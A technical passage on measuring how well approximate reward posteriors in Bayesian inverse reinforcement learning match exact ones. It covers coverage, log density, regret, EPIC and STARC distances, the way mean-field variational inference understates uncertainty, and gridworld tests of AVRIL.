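In a simulation, the researcher knows the true reward and can check whether the posterior contains it. Coverage at the 90% level is the share of tiles, across many simulated worlds, whose true reward lies within the approximation's 90% credible interval:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\, r_i^{\text{true}} \in I_q(i) \,\big]$$

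where $I_q(i)$ is the interval for tile $i$ and the bracketed term counts 1 when the interval contains the true reward. If an approximation has the right mean but half the right standard deviation, its 90% intervals contain the truth only 59% of the time.

Correct coverage is much weaker evidence than poor coverage. Suppose a researcher repeatedly draws a true reward from the prior and simulates demonstrations from an expert who follows the assumed model. Since $p(R)\,p(D \mid R) = p(D)\,p(R \mid D)$, the true reward is distributed like a draw from the exact posterior given those demonstrations, so the exact posterior's 90% interval contains it 90% of the time. But the true reward is also a draw from the prior, so a method that ignored every demonstration and returned the prior would have correct coverage too. So would an exact posterior computed from only one of every five demonstrations.

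Errors on different tiles can also cancel. If an approximation halves the standard deviation on 24% of tiles and doubles it on the rest, the overall coverage of its 90% intervals is still 90%. Even the exact posterior isn't guaranteed to have the nominal coverage in a single hand-made world. The hazard's reward of −30 in the nine-tile world is three standard deviations from the prior mean, so an interval may miss it more because of the prior than because of the approximation.

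The log density of the true reward, $\log q(R_{\text{true}} \mid D)$, rewards narrow distributions as well as correct ones. With rewards from the prior and an expert who fits the model, its average has a direct link to KL divergence:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(R \mid D)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log q(R \mid D)\big] = \mathbb{E}_D\big[\mathrm{KL}(p \,\Vert\, q)\big]$$

The exact posterior therefore has the highest expected log density, and an approximation's shortfall equals its average KL divergence. The same holds for each tile separately, but scoring tiles separately ignores correlations between them. A stable average requires many worlds, because a few confident mistakes can dominate it. For example, if $q$ is normal with standard deviation 0.2 and the true value is 3 units from its mean, the log density is about −112.

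The 2026 tests by Bajgar and colleagues show why both measures are useful. They drew each tile's reward from a normal distribution with mean −1 and a spread of 3, and gave the learner the same distribution as its prior. If 3 is the standard deviation, the prior has 90% coverage by construction before any demonstrations, and an expected log density of −2.52 per tile. ValueWalk's samples had 88.8% coverage and a log density of −2.43, which Bajgar and colleagues estimated with kernels. The prior would look better on coverage alone, but the posterior has the higher log density. The difference is less than 0.1 because five short demonstrations provide little information about most of the 64 tiles.

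ValueWalk's coverage was three standard errors below 90%. One possible reason is that Bajgar and colleagues chose the 10% of tiles with the highest rewards as terminal states, so the locations of these states carried information about rewards that the prior did not use. The coverage guarantee for the exact posterior therefore does not strictly apply.

### Predicted actions and regret

A posterior over rewards also predicts what the expert will do. Averaging the Boltzmann formula over the posterior gives a predicted policy $\bar\pi$, and the total variation distance compares two such policies in a state:

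$$\mathrm{TV}(s) = \frac{1}{2} \sum_a \lvert \bar\pi_p(a \mid s) - \bar\pi_q(a \mid s) \rvert$$

A value of 0.2 means that the probabilities the two policies assign to any set of actions differ by at most 20 percentage points. When the reference consists of samples, the researcher computes the action probabilities for each sample and averages them.

The total variation distance between averaged action probabilities ignores how uncertain each posterior is about them. Suppose the expert goes left with probability 0.9 under half of the exact posterior and 0.1 under the other half. An approximation that is certain the probability is 0.5 has a total variation distance of zero, although a learner using it would not request a demonstration there to reduce its uncertainty. The measure also gives a disagreement about two equally good moves the same weight as one about stepping onto a hazard. It can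 show a much smaller gap between methods than $W_1$ does. AVRIL was 3.5 times as far from the reference as QVIRL by $W_1$, but their total variation distances were 0.25 and 0.21. Bajgar and colleagues checked the spread of the predictions by measuring how often 90% intervals contained the expert's actual action probabilities, but this is another coverage test, and the prior can pass it too.

Regret measures the cost of acting on a posterior. Let $J_R(\pi)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ under reward $R$, and let $\pi_p$ and $\pi_q$ be the policies with the highest expected return under the exact and approximate posteriors. The loss from approximation is then

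$$\mathbb{E}_{R \sim p}\big[\, J_R(\pi_p) - J_R(\pi_q) \,\big]$$

which a researcher estimates by evaluating both policies under each reference sample. It is never negative, apart from sampling error. Regret under the true reward, $J_{R_{\text{true}}}(\pi^*) - J_{R_{\text{true}}}(\pi_q)$, also includes the effects of scarce data and a wrong model, and in a single world a poor approximation can do well by luck.

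Return under the true reward and average return over the reference posterior can rank policies in opposite orders. On the 2026 grids, with returns scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the optimal policy gets 100 under the true reward, ValueWalk's apprentice got 75. Averaged over the reference posterior, the apprentice got 112 and the truly optimal policy got 64, because the optimal policy crosses tiles whose rewards the demonstrations leave uncertain. For an apprentice that avoids risk, CVaR averages over the worst 10% of the posterior instead of all of it, so only 500 of 5,000 samples contribute to the estimate.

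Regret depends on the environment and on the planner. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) describe a user who prefers A to B and B to C, and a learner who infers that the user prefers A to C and C to B. The learner still goes to A and has no regret, but if A becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the worst option. They also point out that a poor result can come from a planner that failed to optimise a good reward.

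### Reward differences that leave behaviour unchanged

KL divergence, $W_1$ and coverage all treat rewards as plain numbers, but different numbers can describe the same preferences. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the optimal policies unchanged, and so does potential shaping. According to *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, any other change to the rewards can make the learned policy suboptimal unless one assumes more about the environment. Skalse and colleagues identified another change that preserves the optimal policies when the environment is known, which is to redistribute reward among an action's possible outcomes. They also show that the scale of the rewards can be inferred from the behavior of a Boltzmann-rational expert with a known $\beta$. Doubling every reward reduces the expert's mistakes just as doubling $\beta$ would.

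Distances between raw rewards include these harmless differences. In the nine-tile world, $R_1$ and $R_2$ differ by 12 at the goal and 1.2 on every other tile, a Euclidean distance of 12.5, yet they predict identical behaviour. Raising only the hazard's reward in $R_1$, from −1.8 to −1.6, changes the reward vector by a distance of 0.2 but makes the optimal agent cross the hazard instead of going around it. An approximation that misses part of the ridge between $R_1$ and $R_2$ can therefore have a large $W_1$ distance from the exact posterior and still produce the right policy.

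Adding a constant to every reward is a special case. If episodes never end, it raises the return of every policy equally, so the ranking of policies stays the same. If episodes can end, it rewards the agent for keeping the episode going. With 2 added to every tile in $R_1$, an agent next to the goal gets a return of 12.8 by stepping onto it and 20 by staying where it is forever. The formal definition that Skalse and colleagues use rules this change out by requiring the potential to be zero in terminal states. The same requirement is why $R_2$ subtracts ten times as much at the goal as elsewhere.

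Whether a difference is harmless therefore depends on where the agent will use the reward. If the goal tile stopped ending the episode, an $R_1$ agent would stay on it and collect 10 at every step, while an $R_2$ agent would avoid it.

### Distances built to ignore harmless differences

EPIC, which stands for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, is a distance that Gleave and colleagues designed to be zero for rewards that differ only by scaling and shaping. It first puts each reward function into a standard form:

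$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

where the capital letters are states and actions drawn independently from distributions that the researcher chooses. The added terms cancel any potential. EPIC then computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two standardised rewards over a chosen set of transitions, and the distance is $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$. It ranges from 0 for equivalent rewards to 1 for opposite ones.

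The calculation ignores the environment's transition rules, so it can include impossible transitions. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) warns that learned rewards may be inaccurate on these transitions because they fall outside the training data, and proposes a variant called DARD that takes the rules into account.

A more basic problem is that EPIC can put gridworld rewards that lead to the same behaviour further apart than rewards that don't. When rewards depend only on the state, the standard form reduces to $\gamma$ times the difference between the reward of $s'$ and the average reward, so EPIC measures only the correlation between the raw tile rewards. With all nine tiles weighted equally, the distance between $R_1$ and $R_2$ is 0.17, although they lead to the same behaviour. The distance between $R_1$ and $R_1 + 2$ is 0, although an agent heads for the goal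 under $R_1$ and never finishes under $R_1 + 2$. If the exit is included as a tenth state with zero reward, the distances are 0.17 and 0.03, so the first is still larger. Gleave and colleagues developed EPIC for episodes that never end and for comparisons across all possible rules of movement, whereas $R_1$ and $R_2$ lead to the same behaviour only because of how this grid's episodes end.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, define a family of distances for a particular environment. One version starts from

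$$c(R)(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[R(s,a,S') - V^{\pi}(s) + \gamma V^{\pi}(S')\big]$$

where $V^{\pi}$ is the expected return under any fixed policy, such as random movement, and $S'$ follows the real rules of movement. It then divides the result by its overall size and measures an ordinary distance. This removes shaping, redistribution among outcomes and scale. The distance is zero exactly when two reward functions rank all policies in the same order, so $R_1$ and $R_2$ are at distance zero and $R_1$ plus 2 is not.

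Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of reward functions in randomly generated environments with 32 states. The correlation between distance and regret was 0.78 for EPIC and DARD and 0.86 for the corresponding STARC distance. Estimating STARC from samples is less reliable than calculating it exactly, which is possible in a small gridworld with known rules. In a simulated robot-arm task, they estimated a distance of about 0.9 between two equivalent rewards, whose true distance is 0.

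Both EPIC and STARC compare one reward function with another. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to comparing posteriors. It averages EPIC over pairs of rewards from a single posterior to measure how much disagreement remains within it. A learner that asks people to choose between two behaviours can then select the question expected to reduce this average most, and stop asking about differences that do not affect behaviour. Nobody appears to have used EPIC or STARC to compare an approximate reward posterior with an exact one.

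Averaging a reward distance $d$ over pairs with one member from each posterior would not be enough, because two draws from the same wide posterior also differ. The energy distance, a standard statistic, subtracts that internal disagreement:

$$2\,\mathbb{E}\,d(R_p, R_q) - \mathbb{E}\,d(R_p, R_p') - \mathbb{E}\,d(R_q, R_q')$$

Here $R_p$ and $R_p'$ are independent draws from $p$, and $R_q$ and $R_q'$ are independent draws from $q$. If $d$ is a Euclidean version of STARC, the gap is zero only when the two posteriors give standardised rewards the same distribution. This version of $d$ divides each reward by its size, so the gap ignores scale. A researcher who wants to predict how often the expert errs should leave out that division, because the error rate depends on scale.

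| Measure | Question it answers | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| $\mathrm{KL}(q \Vert p)$ | Does the approximation put probability where the exact posterior has almost none? | Missing peaks and tails; hard to estimate for whole reward functions |
| $\mathrm{KL}(p \Vert q)$ | Does the approximation leave out rewards that the exact posterior includes? | Harmless reward differences count; also hard to estimate |
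| $W_1$, tile by tile | How far apart are the two distributions, in units of reward? | Correlations; wrong means and wrong spreads look alike |
| Total variation between predicted policies | Do the posteriors predict the same actions? | Uncertainty about the prediction; the cost of a wrong action |
| Log density of the true reward | How much probability is near the truth? | Correlations, if computed tile by tile; a few bad misses can dominate |
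| Coverage | Do the intervals contain the truth at the stated rate? | The untouched prior passes; errors can cancel across tiles |
| Regret | How much return does acting on the approximation lose? | Errors that do not change the policy in this environment |
| EPIC | Do two reward functions agree, apart from scaling and shaping? | Effects of episodes ending; compares single rewards, not posteriors |
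| STARC | Do two reward functions rank policies alike in this environment? | Scale; other environments; compares single rewards, not posteriors |

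## Why does variational inference understate uncertainty?

Variational inference recovers the exact posterior $p$ only if $p$ belongs to the family of distributions it searches. Reward posteriors are often correlated, skewed or split between competing explanations, and distributions in the usual families have none of these features, so none of them matches $p$ exactly. Which approximation $q$ the search selects then depends on the divergence it minimizes. The standard choice, $\mathrm{KL}(q \Vert p)$, penalizes a $q$ that is too wide more heavily than one that is too narrow.

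### The evidence lower bound

Substituting Bayes' rule for the posterior in $\mathrm{KL}(q \Vert p)$ moves the intractable integral $p(D)$ into a term of its own:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \Vert p) = \log p(D) - \Big( \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(D \mid R)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(R) \,\Vert\, p(R)\big) \Big)$$

The quantity in the large brackets is the evidence lower bound. A KL divergence is never negative, so the bound never exceeds $\log p(D)$, the log evidence. Since $p(D)$ does not depend on $q$, raising the bound lowers $\mathrm{KL}(q \Vert p)$ by the same amount.

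The bound is the average log-likelihood minus a penalty for departing from the prior. The average log-likelihood is highest when $q$ concentrates on the rewards that best explain the demonstrations. The penalty grows without limit as $q$ shrinks towards a single point.

The likelihood term still requires planning for each sampled reward function. Chan and van der Schaar start AVRIL from this bound, with a neural network that outputs a separate mean and variance for the reward in each state. They then replace the many sets of Q-values with a single learned Q-function, which separately narrows the posterior. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Zhao and Wu, 2026) also uses the same bound to fit a reward distribution, with a likelihood that favours rewards under which the expert's whole distribution of returns is at least as good as the learner's.

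### Two directions, two kinds of error

Because $\mathrm{KL}(q \Vert p)$ is an average over $q$, it penalises $q$ heavily for placing probability where $p$ has very little, and only lightly for missing regions where $p$ has more. If $p$ and $q$ are normal with the same mean, the divergence is 0.32 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) when $q$ has half the standard deviation of $p$, and 0.81 nats when it has twice the standard deviation.

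For $\mathrm{KL}(p \Vert q)$, the two figures swap. Minka (2005), in *Divergence measures and message passing*, calls $\mathrm{KL}(q \Vert p)$ exclusive and $\mathrm{KL}(p \Vert q)$ inclusive. When $p$ has two well-separated peaks, a single Gaussian fitted with the exclusive divergence covers only one of them, so people often call this divergence mode-seeking. A Gaussian fitted with the inclusive divergence covers both peaks and the empty space between them.

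$\mathrm{KL}(q \Vert p)$ doesn't always produce a narrow fit. Suppose 100 identical Gaussians in a row, spaced one standard deviation apart, together form a plateau. A $q$ that is 15 times as wide as one Gaussian then scores about 2.7 nats better than a $q$ as wide as one. Minka, who gives the example of 100 Gaussians, writes that the best $q$ is only as wide as one of them, but that is true of more extreme exclusive divergences, not of $\mathrm{KL}(q \Vert p)$. The fit becomes too narrow when a wider $q$ would have to cover regions that the posterior rules out, as it does when rewards are correlated.

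### Two exits with unknown rewards

A small example, which is an original calculation and not a published result, can be solved by hand. A grid has two terminal tiles, equally far from the start, with unknown rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$. Each has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 9. The expert's choice between the two exits depends only on the difference between their rewards, so suppose that the demonstrations act like a measurement of $r_1 - r_2$ that came out at 2, with variance 1. (A Boltzmann likelihood is not exactly Gaussian, but this version has a closed-form answer.)

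The precision matrix, which is the inverse of the covariance matrix, is convenient here because independent pieces of evidence simply add up. The prior contributes 1/9 to each diagonal entry. The measurement contributes 1 to each diagonal entry and −1 to the others:

$$\Lambda = \begin{pmatrix} 10/9 & -1 \\ -1 & 10/9 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma = \Lambda^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 4.74 & 4.26 \\ 4.26 & 4.74 \end{pmatrix}$$

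The two rewards have posterior means of 0.95 and −0.95. Each has a variance of 4.74, and their correlation is 0.9. Their difference has a variance of only 0.95. Their sum has a variance of 18, the same as under the prior, because the demonstrations provide no information about the overall level of the rewards.

Now fit a mean-field approximation, which treats the rewards as independent. It gets both means right, and by symmetry it gives both rewards the same variance $s$. The part of the evidence lower bound that depends on $s$ is

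$$-s - \frac{s}{9} + \log s$$

The first term comes from the likelihood. The difference between two independent rewards has variance $2s$, which lowers the average log-likelihood by $s$ when the measurement has variance 1. The other two terms come from the prior penalty. Setting the derivative to zero gives $1/s = 10/9$, so $s$ is 0.90.

The mean-field variance is therefore less than a fifth of the true variance of 4.74. A 90% mean-field interval for one exit's reward extends 1.56 on either side of the mean and contains only about 53% of the exact posterior probability. $\mathrm{KL}(q \Vert p)$ is 0.83 nats, while $\mathrm{KL}(p \Vert q)$ is 3.43 nats.

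The optimiser does not reach the correct variance because widening $s$ from 0.90 to 4.74 would lower the average log-likelihood by 3.84 nats and reduce the prior penalty by only 1.23. Under the exact posterior, when one exit's reward is high, so is the other's. Independent draws often pair a high reward at one exit with a low one at the other, which contradicts the demonstrations, and an independent $q$ can avoid such pairs only by narrowing.

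### The general Gaussian result

For any Gaussian posterior, the mean-field fit has the right mean, and its variance for reward $i$ is $1/\Lambda_{ii}$, the reciprocal of the matching diagonal entry of the precision matrix. Margossian, Pillaud-Vivien and Saul (2024), in *Variational Inference for Uncertainty Quantification*, trace this result to Turner and Sahani (2011), in *Two problems with variational expectation maximisation for time series models*, and give a short proof that it can never exceed the true variance. In a Gaussian, $1/\Lambda_{ii}$ is the variance that $r_i$ would still have for someone who knew all the other rewards, written $r_{-i}$ below. The law of total variance then gives

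$$\mathrm{Var}(r_i) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(r_i \mid r_{-i})\big] + \mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[r_i \mid r_{-i}]\big) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\Lambda_{ii}}$$

The two sides are equal only when $r_i$ is uncorrelated with every other reward. In the example, knowing $r_2$ would provide a measurement of $r_1$ with variance 1, and combining it with the prior would give a variance of 0.90.

So the mean-field fit gives the uncertainty about one tile's reward assuming the rest of the reward function is known, which is not the uncertainty most users have in mind. The ridge between $R_1$ and $R_2$ in the nine-tile world is a bad case for it, because knowing eight of the rewards would reveal the position along the ridge and so give a good idea of the ninth. A mean-field fit would therefore cover only a small part of the ridge's length.

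### Overstated uncertainty about comparisons

Although the mean-field approximation makes the variances of individual tiles too narrow, it can overstate uncertainty about combinations of them. In the two-exit example, it gives $r_1 - r_2$ a variance of 1.80, nearly twice the exact 0.95. The demonstrations measured only this difference. They did not measure the sum, and the approximation greatly understates its variance, giving 1.80 where the exact figure is 18.

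*Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (Odgers, Riegler and colleagues, 2026) proves that this pattern is general in Bayesian linear regression when the prior is equally wide in every direction. For inputs like those in the training data, the average variance of a mean-field prediction is at least as large as that of an exact one. The paper also shows that the ratios of mean-field to exact variance along the eigenvectors of the exact posterior (its independent directions) always average 1. In the two-exit example, the ratios are 1.9 for the difference and 0.1 for the sum.

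Because of this balance, when there are many unknowns and little data, the approximation is slightly too narrow in most directions and much too wide in the few that the data constrain. Suppose that 64 tiles have the same prior as before, and that the demonstrations provide a comparison between the total rewards of two routes of 32 tiles each. Ignoring discounting, the prior variance of the difference between the totals is 576. If the comparison acts like a measurement with variance 64, the exact posterior variance is 57.6. The mean-field variance is 505, so the approximation loses most of the information that the demonstrations provide about the difference. The variance of each individual tile is nearly right, at 7.9 compared with an exact 8.9.

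Odgers and colleagues found the same effect when they fitted a smooth curve with 16 basis functions and then with 1,024. The exact posterior's predictions hardly changed, but the mean-field intervals became much too wide. Their theorem does not cover Boltzmann likelihoods, and their evidence beyond linear models is preliminary, chiefly a comparison of one small neural network with one large one. The analogy with reward inference is still close, because an expert's actions reveal differences between returns, which are linear in the rewards. A mean-field reward posterior is therefore likely to understate uncertainty about the reward of a tile and overstate uncertainty about which of two demonstrated routes is better.

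### What a factorised fit can match

Margossian and colleagues prove that if the exact posterior has correlations, no factorised approximation can match more than one of three things: the variances of the individual unknowns, the diagonal entries of the precision matrix, or the determinant of the covariance matrix, which for a Gaussian fixes the entropy, a measure of overall spread. The theorem holds for any method of choosing the approximation, and neither distribution has to be Gaussian.

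If the rewards of two exits are independent, their sum and difference have the same variance. In the exact posterior, the variance is 18 for the sum and 0.95 for the difference, so no choice of $s$ can match both.

Different divergences resolve the conflict differently, and for Gaussians Margossian and colleagues prove that they always do so in the same order. Their list includes the Rényi divergences, whose order $\alpha$ runs from $\mathrm{KL}(q \Vert p)$ near 0 to $\mathrm{KL}(p \Vert q)$ near 1, and two score-based divergences, which compare the slopes of the log densities. Applying their formulas to the two exits gives:

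| Distribution | Variance of each reward | Variance of the difference | Variance of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 4.74 | 0.95 | 18.0 |
| Score-based fit, averaged over $q$ | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| $\mathrm{KL}(q \Vert p)$ fit | 0.90 | 1.80 | 1.80 |
| Rényi fit, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 2.06 | 4.13 | 4.13 |
| $\mathrm{KL}(p \Vert q)$ fit | 4.74 | 9.47 | 9.47 |
| Score-based fit, averaged over $p$ | 8.57 | 17.1 | 17.1 |

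The $\mathrm{KL}(q \Vert p)$ fit matches the precisions and comes closest to the true uncertainty in the difference between the rewards, but it gives each reward about a tenth of its true variance. The $\mathrm{KL}(p \Vert q)$ fit matches the variances, which makes the difference ten times too uncertain. The Rényi fit happens to match the entropy.

Margossian and Saul explain in *The Shrinkage-Delinkage Trade-off* (2023) that ignoring correlations raises the entropy, while shrinking the variances lowers it. For the two exits, ignoring the correlation adds 0.83 nats and shrinking the variances removes 1.66, which leaves a shortfall of 0.83. When every pair of unknowns has the same correlation, the shortfall grows only with the logarithm of the number of unknowns, while the entropy grows in proportion to that number. A mean-field fit can therefore have nearly the right entropy but badly wrong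 variances, so checking entropy alone would miss the problem.

### Two rival explanations

A mean-field fit to a correlated posterior has the right centre but is too narrow. If the posterior has separate modes, the fit can miss one entirely, and with it a possible explanation of the expert's behaviour. Suppose an expert keeps returning to a state whose best action leads at random to one of two tiles, and the evidence suggests that one tile is worth 10 and the other 0 but doesn't settle which. The exact posterior puts 70% of its probability near $(r_1, r_2) = (10, 0)$ and 30% near $(0, 10)$, with a standard deviation of 1 around each point.

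An independent distribution that covers only the first explanation has a $\mathrm{KL}(q \Vert p)$ of $-\log 0.7$, or 0.36 nats. One that covers only the second has a divergence of $-\log 0.3$, or 1.20 nats. An independent distribution could cover both by giving each reward its correct marginal distribution, so that $r_1$ is near 10 with probability 0.7 and near 0 otherwise, with the probabilities reversed for $r_2$. But independence would then put 21% of the probability on both tiles being worth about 10 and another 21% on both being worth about 0. The exact posterior gives these two cases almost no probability, so the divergence is about 18 nats. Minimising the divergence therefore selects the distribution that covers only the first explanation.

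Sheng, Wu and González-Sanz (2025), in *Mode Collapse of Mean-Field Variational Inference*, prove that this must happen when two modes are far enough apart in at least two unknowns. Their proof uses the argument just given, that a product distribution with probability in two opposite corners must also have some in the other two. Their bound implies that the best mean-field fit gives one of the two explanations here less than 0.15% of the probability. The theorem allows each reward's distribution to take any shape, so the independence assumption causes the collapse, and a more flexible curve for each tile would not prevent it. If the modes differed in only one reward, a factorised distribution with a two-peaked curve for that reward could represent both, but a factorised Gaussian could not.

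The choice of mode is also unstable. When two modes are equally compact and uncorrelated, the fit switches modes as the first one's share of the posterior crosses 50%. A single extra demonstration might raise that share from 49% to 51% and move the approximation to the other mode. When the modes differ in shape, the fit can settle on the less probable one. Sheng and colleagues derive a formula under which a mode with the two-exit example's correlation of 0.9 would need almost 70% of the probability to be chosen over an uncorrelated one, because the mean-field family fits it less well.

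Minka gives an even simpler example. A variable $x$ is 1 with probability 3/4 and 0 with probability 1/4, and a second variable $y$ always equals $x$. Adding $y$ provides no information about $x$, yet the mean-field fit assigns probability 1 to both variables being 1. Minimising $\mathrm{KL}(p \Vert q)$ instead preserves the 3/4, but it puts 3/8 of the probability on impossible combinations in which $x$ and $y$ differ. Minimising any divergence in Minka's family with $\alpha$ of 0.5 or less also puts all the probability on both variables being 1. Moving halfway towards the inclusive divergence, which corrected the entropy for the two exits, would therefore not have recovered the second mode here.

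### Remedies and what they cost

The most direct way to capture correlations is to use a Gaussian with a full covariance matrix, which reproduces the two-exit posterior exactly but needs many more parameters. On a grid of 64 tiles, a mean-field Gaussian has 128 parameters and a full one has 2,144. With 1,000 states, the numbers are 2,000 and 501,500. A full Gaussian is still symmetric with one peak, so it cannot reproduce the long lower tail of the hazard's reward in the 2024 grid, and under $\mathrm{KL}(q \Vert p)$ it would still fit only one of the two explanations above. Margossian and colleagues point out that a symmetric fit to a lopsided posterior may have to get either the mode or the mean wrong. An error in the mean is more worrying because it can change the apprentice's policy.

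A richer family can represent more shapes. Sheng and colleagues propose keeping the independent distributions but rotating the axes first. In the two-exit problem, the rotated axes are the sum and the difference, which are independent, so the fit is exact. Rotation also solves the example with two explanations. Sheng and colleagues tested the method on two posteriors, each with two equally probable modes. The ordinary mean-field fit gave the neglected mode no probability in any of five runs. The rotated fit gave the smaller mode an average of 27% for a simulated mixture and 30% for data on the Old Faithful geyser's eruptions, instead of 50%. These weights are much better but still far from correct, and the problems had only three and five unknowns. For 64 tiles, a rotation adds 2,016 parameters. The search may also stop at a poor solution, so they recommend several random starts. They leave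 posteriors with more than two modes to future work.

Changing the divergence is harder than it looks. Minimising $\mathrm{KL}(p \Vert q)$ requires averages over the exact posterior, which the user lacks. Margossian and colleagues obtained them from long MCMC runs, but anyone who can do those runs has little need for the approximation. Rényi divergences avoid this requirement, but estimates of them are very noisy. Margossian and colleagues used 10,000 draws in each of 1,000 iterations, and even so tried these divergences only on problems with few dimensions. If every draw were a reward function that needed its own planning, that would mean solving 10 million planning problems. With score-based divergences, the best fit can have a variance of zero or infinity when there are three or more correlated unknowns.

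The ordering in the table is also unreliable outside the Gaussian case. In the same study, the entropies followed the predicted order in all six test problems, but the individual variances followed it in only three. Margossian and colleagues cite an argument from earlier work that, in high dimensions, it is easier to improve results by enlarging the family than by changing the divergence.

The simplest fix is to multiply all the mean-field variances by a constant, which Odgers and colleagues call the temperature. They compared mean-field and exact predictions on standard regression datasets, using models with 500 basis functions. The temperature that gave the closest match was below 1 for data like the training set and always higher, often above 1, for other data. For the two exits, the constant that recovers the exact variance is 0.53 for the difference between the rewards, 5.3 for either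 reward alone and 10 for their sum.

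## How far off are approximate posteriors in gridworld tests?

AVRIL and QVIRL appear to be the only variational methods that anyone has compared with a reference posterior over rewards. In gridworlds, AVRIL's reward distributions were often far too narrow, and ordinary mode-seeking does not fully explain why. QVIRL came much closer to the reference. Bajgar and colleagues ran all of these comparisons, and they also developed both QVIRL and the sampler that supplies the reference.

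### AVRIL's objective

The evidence lower bound contains an average log-likelihood over reward functions drawn from $q$, and each draw has its own optimal Q-values. To avoid planning for every draw, Chan and van der Schaar replaced all of those Q-values with one learned Q-function, $Q_\theta$, and trained it alongside the reward distribution $q_\phi$. Training maximises a sum over the demonstrated steps, each of which goes from $s$ to $s'$ by action $a$ and continues with action $a'$:

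$$\sum_{(s,a,s',a') \in D} \Big[ \log \frac{e^{\beta Q_\theta(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta Q_\theta(s,b)}} \;-\; \mathrm{KL}\big(q_\phi(R(s,a)) \,\Vert\, p(R(s,a))\big) \;+\; \lambda \log q_\phi\big(Q_\theta(s,a) - \gamma Q_\theta(s',a')\big) \Big]$$

The first term is the Boltzmann log-likelihood of the expert's action under $Q_\theta$. On its own, this term amounts to behavioural cloning, which copies the expert's actions by supervised learning and involves no reward. The second term penalises reward distributions that differ from the prior.

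The third term links the reward distribution to the Q-function. By the Bellman equation, $Q_\theta(s,a) - \gamma Q_\theta(s',a')$ is the reward that the Q-function implies for the step, and the term is high when $q_\phi$ gives this implied reward a high density. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the term's weight. If $\lambda$ were zero, the best reward distribution would be the prior, because the demonstrations affect $q_\phi$ only through this term.

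Chan and van der Schaar concede that training both parts at once is "theoretically suspect", since a Q-function corresponds to a single reward function and cannot represent a distribution over them. They settled for a Q-function whose policy reflects the expected reward.

### Why a single Q-function removes variance

In the exact posterior, the variance of any reward has two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(R) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(R \mid Q^*)\big] + \mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[R \mid Q^*]\big)$$

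If the learner knows the rules of movement, the optimal Q-values determine the rewards exactly, so the first part of the posterior's variance is zero. All of the variance therefore comes from uncertainty about the Q-values, and AVRIL has no such uncertainty. The spread in its reward distribution comes instead from a balance between the KL term and the consistency term.

That balance has a simple solution, which is an original calculation and not a published result. Take one reward with a normal prior of variance $\sigma_0^2$, and let $v$ be its variance under $q_\phi$. Suppose that $n$ implied rewards bear on it, at a root-mean-square distance $d$ from the mean of $q_\phi$. The part of the objective that depends on $v$ is

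$$\frac{1 - n\lambda}{2} \log v \;-\; \frac{v}{2\sigma_0^2} \;-\; \frac{n\lambda d^2}{2v}$$

When the implied rewards agree with the mean, $d$ is zero and the best variance is $(1 - n\lambda)\,\sigma_0^2$ if $n\lambda$ is below 1, and zero otherwise. This formula does not include the amount of evidence in the demonstrations, which can affect the variance only by changing $d$.

In the earlier example with two exits, a mean-field fit to the true evidence lower bound gave a variance of 0.90, compared with 4.74 for the exact posterior and 9 for the prior. The mean-field variance is too small, but it depends on how precisely the demonstrations measure the difference between the exits. By contrast, AVRIL's objective with $\lambda = 0.5$ and $n = 1$ gives a variance between 4.5 and 4.8 whether the demonstrations are almost uninformative or determine the difference completely. With $\lambda = 1$,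 it gives zero in both cases.

The coefficient also affects the means. When the prior mean is zero and the implied rewards are small, the mean of $q_\phi$ is roughly $n\lambda$ times the implied reward. A small coefficient therefore leaves the distribution near the prior, while a large one shrinks it to a point at the implied reward. Between these extremes, the width can be about right, but only by coincidence.

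### AVRIL on nine tiles

Chan and van der Schaar's own 2021 gridworld test compared AVRIL with the true reward and did not include an exact posterior. They drew heat maps of the true reward, how often the expert visited each tile, and the mean and standard deviation of the learned reward. The standard deviation was high where the expert had seldom been, which they interpreted as uncertainty from missing data. But the original objective has no terms for tiles that the expert never visited, so training does not narrow the distributions there, and the same pattern would appear whether or not the standard deviations were correct.

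Bajgar and colleagues made the first comparison with MCMC in 2024, on the three-by-three grid they used to validate ValueWalk. They ran AVRIL in its original form and in a model-based form that uses the rules of movement and applies the KL term to every tile. AVRIL converged in 43 seconds. Its marginal distributions were so narrow that they had to be plotted on a reward axis covering about a quarter of the range used for the MCMC samples. The true rewards of the goal and the hazard were both extremely unlikely under AVRIL's posterior.

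The original form also gave the hazard a reward no lower than that of most other tiles, because the expert never stepped there. The hazard lay on the shortest route to the goal, so a learner that knows the rules of movement can treat the expert's avoidance of it as evidence that its reward is low. The model-based form corrected this fault, but its distributions were still normal, so it could not reproduce the strong skew in the hazard's exact posterior. Bajgar and colleagues reported no numerical distance between the posteriors, so this test shows a large difference without measuring it.

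The 2026 test by Bajgar and colleagues used a three-by-three grid with a goal worth 100, a hazard worth −30, and a 10% chance of a random move. The prior had a standard deviation of 66. The expert provided five trajectories from the top left corner to the goal through the middle tile, and slipped once into the bottom right corner. With $\lambda$ at 0.2, the model-based AVRIL gave five of the nine rewards a standard deviation below 0.2. For the same five, the MCMC samples had standard deviations between 40 and 64. A 90% interval from a distribution as narrow as AVRIL's would contain less than 1% of the probability in a normal posterior with a standard deviation of 40.

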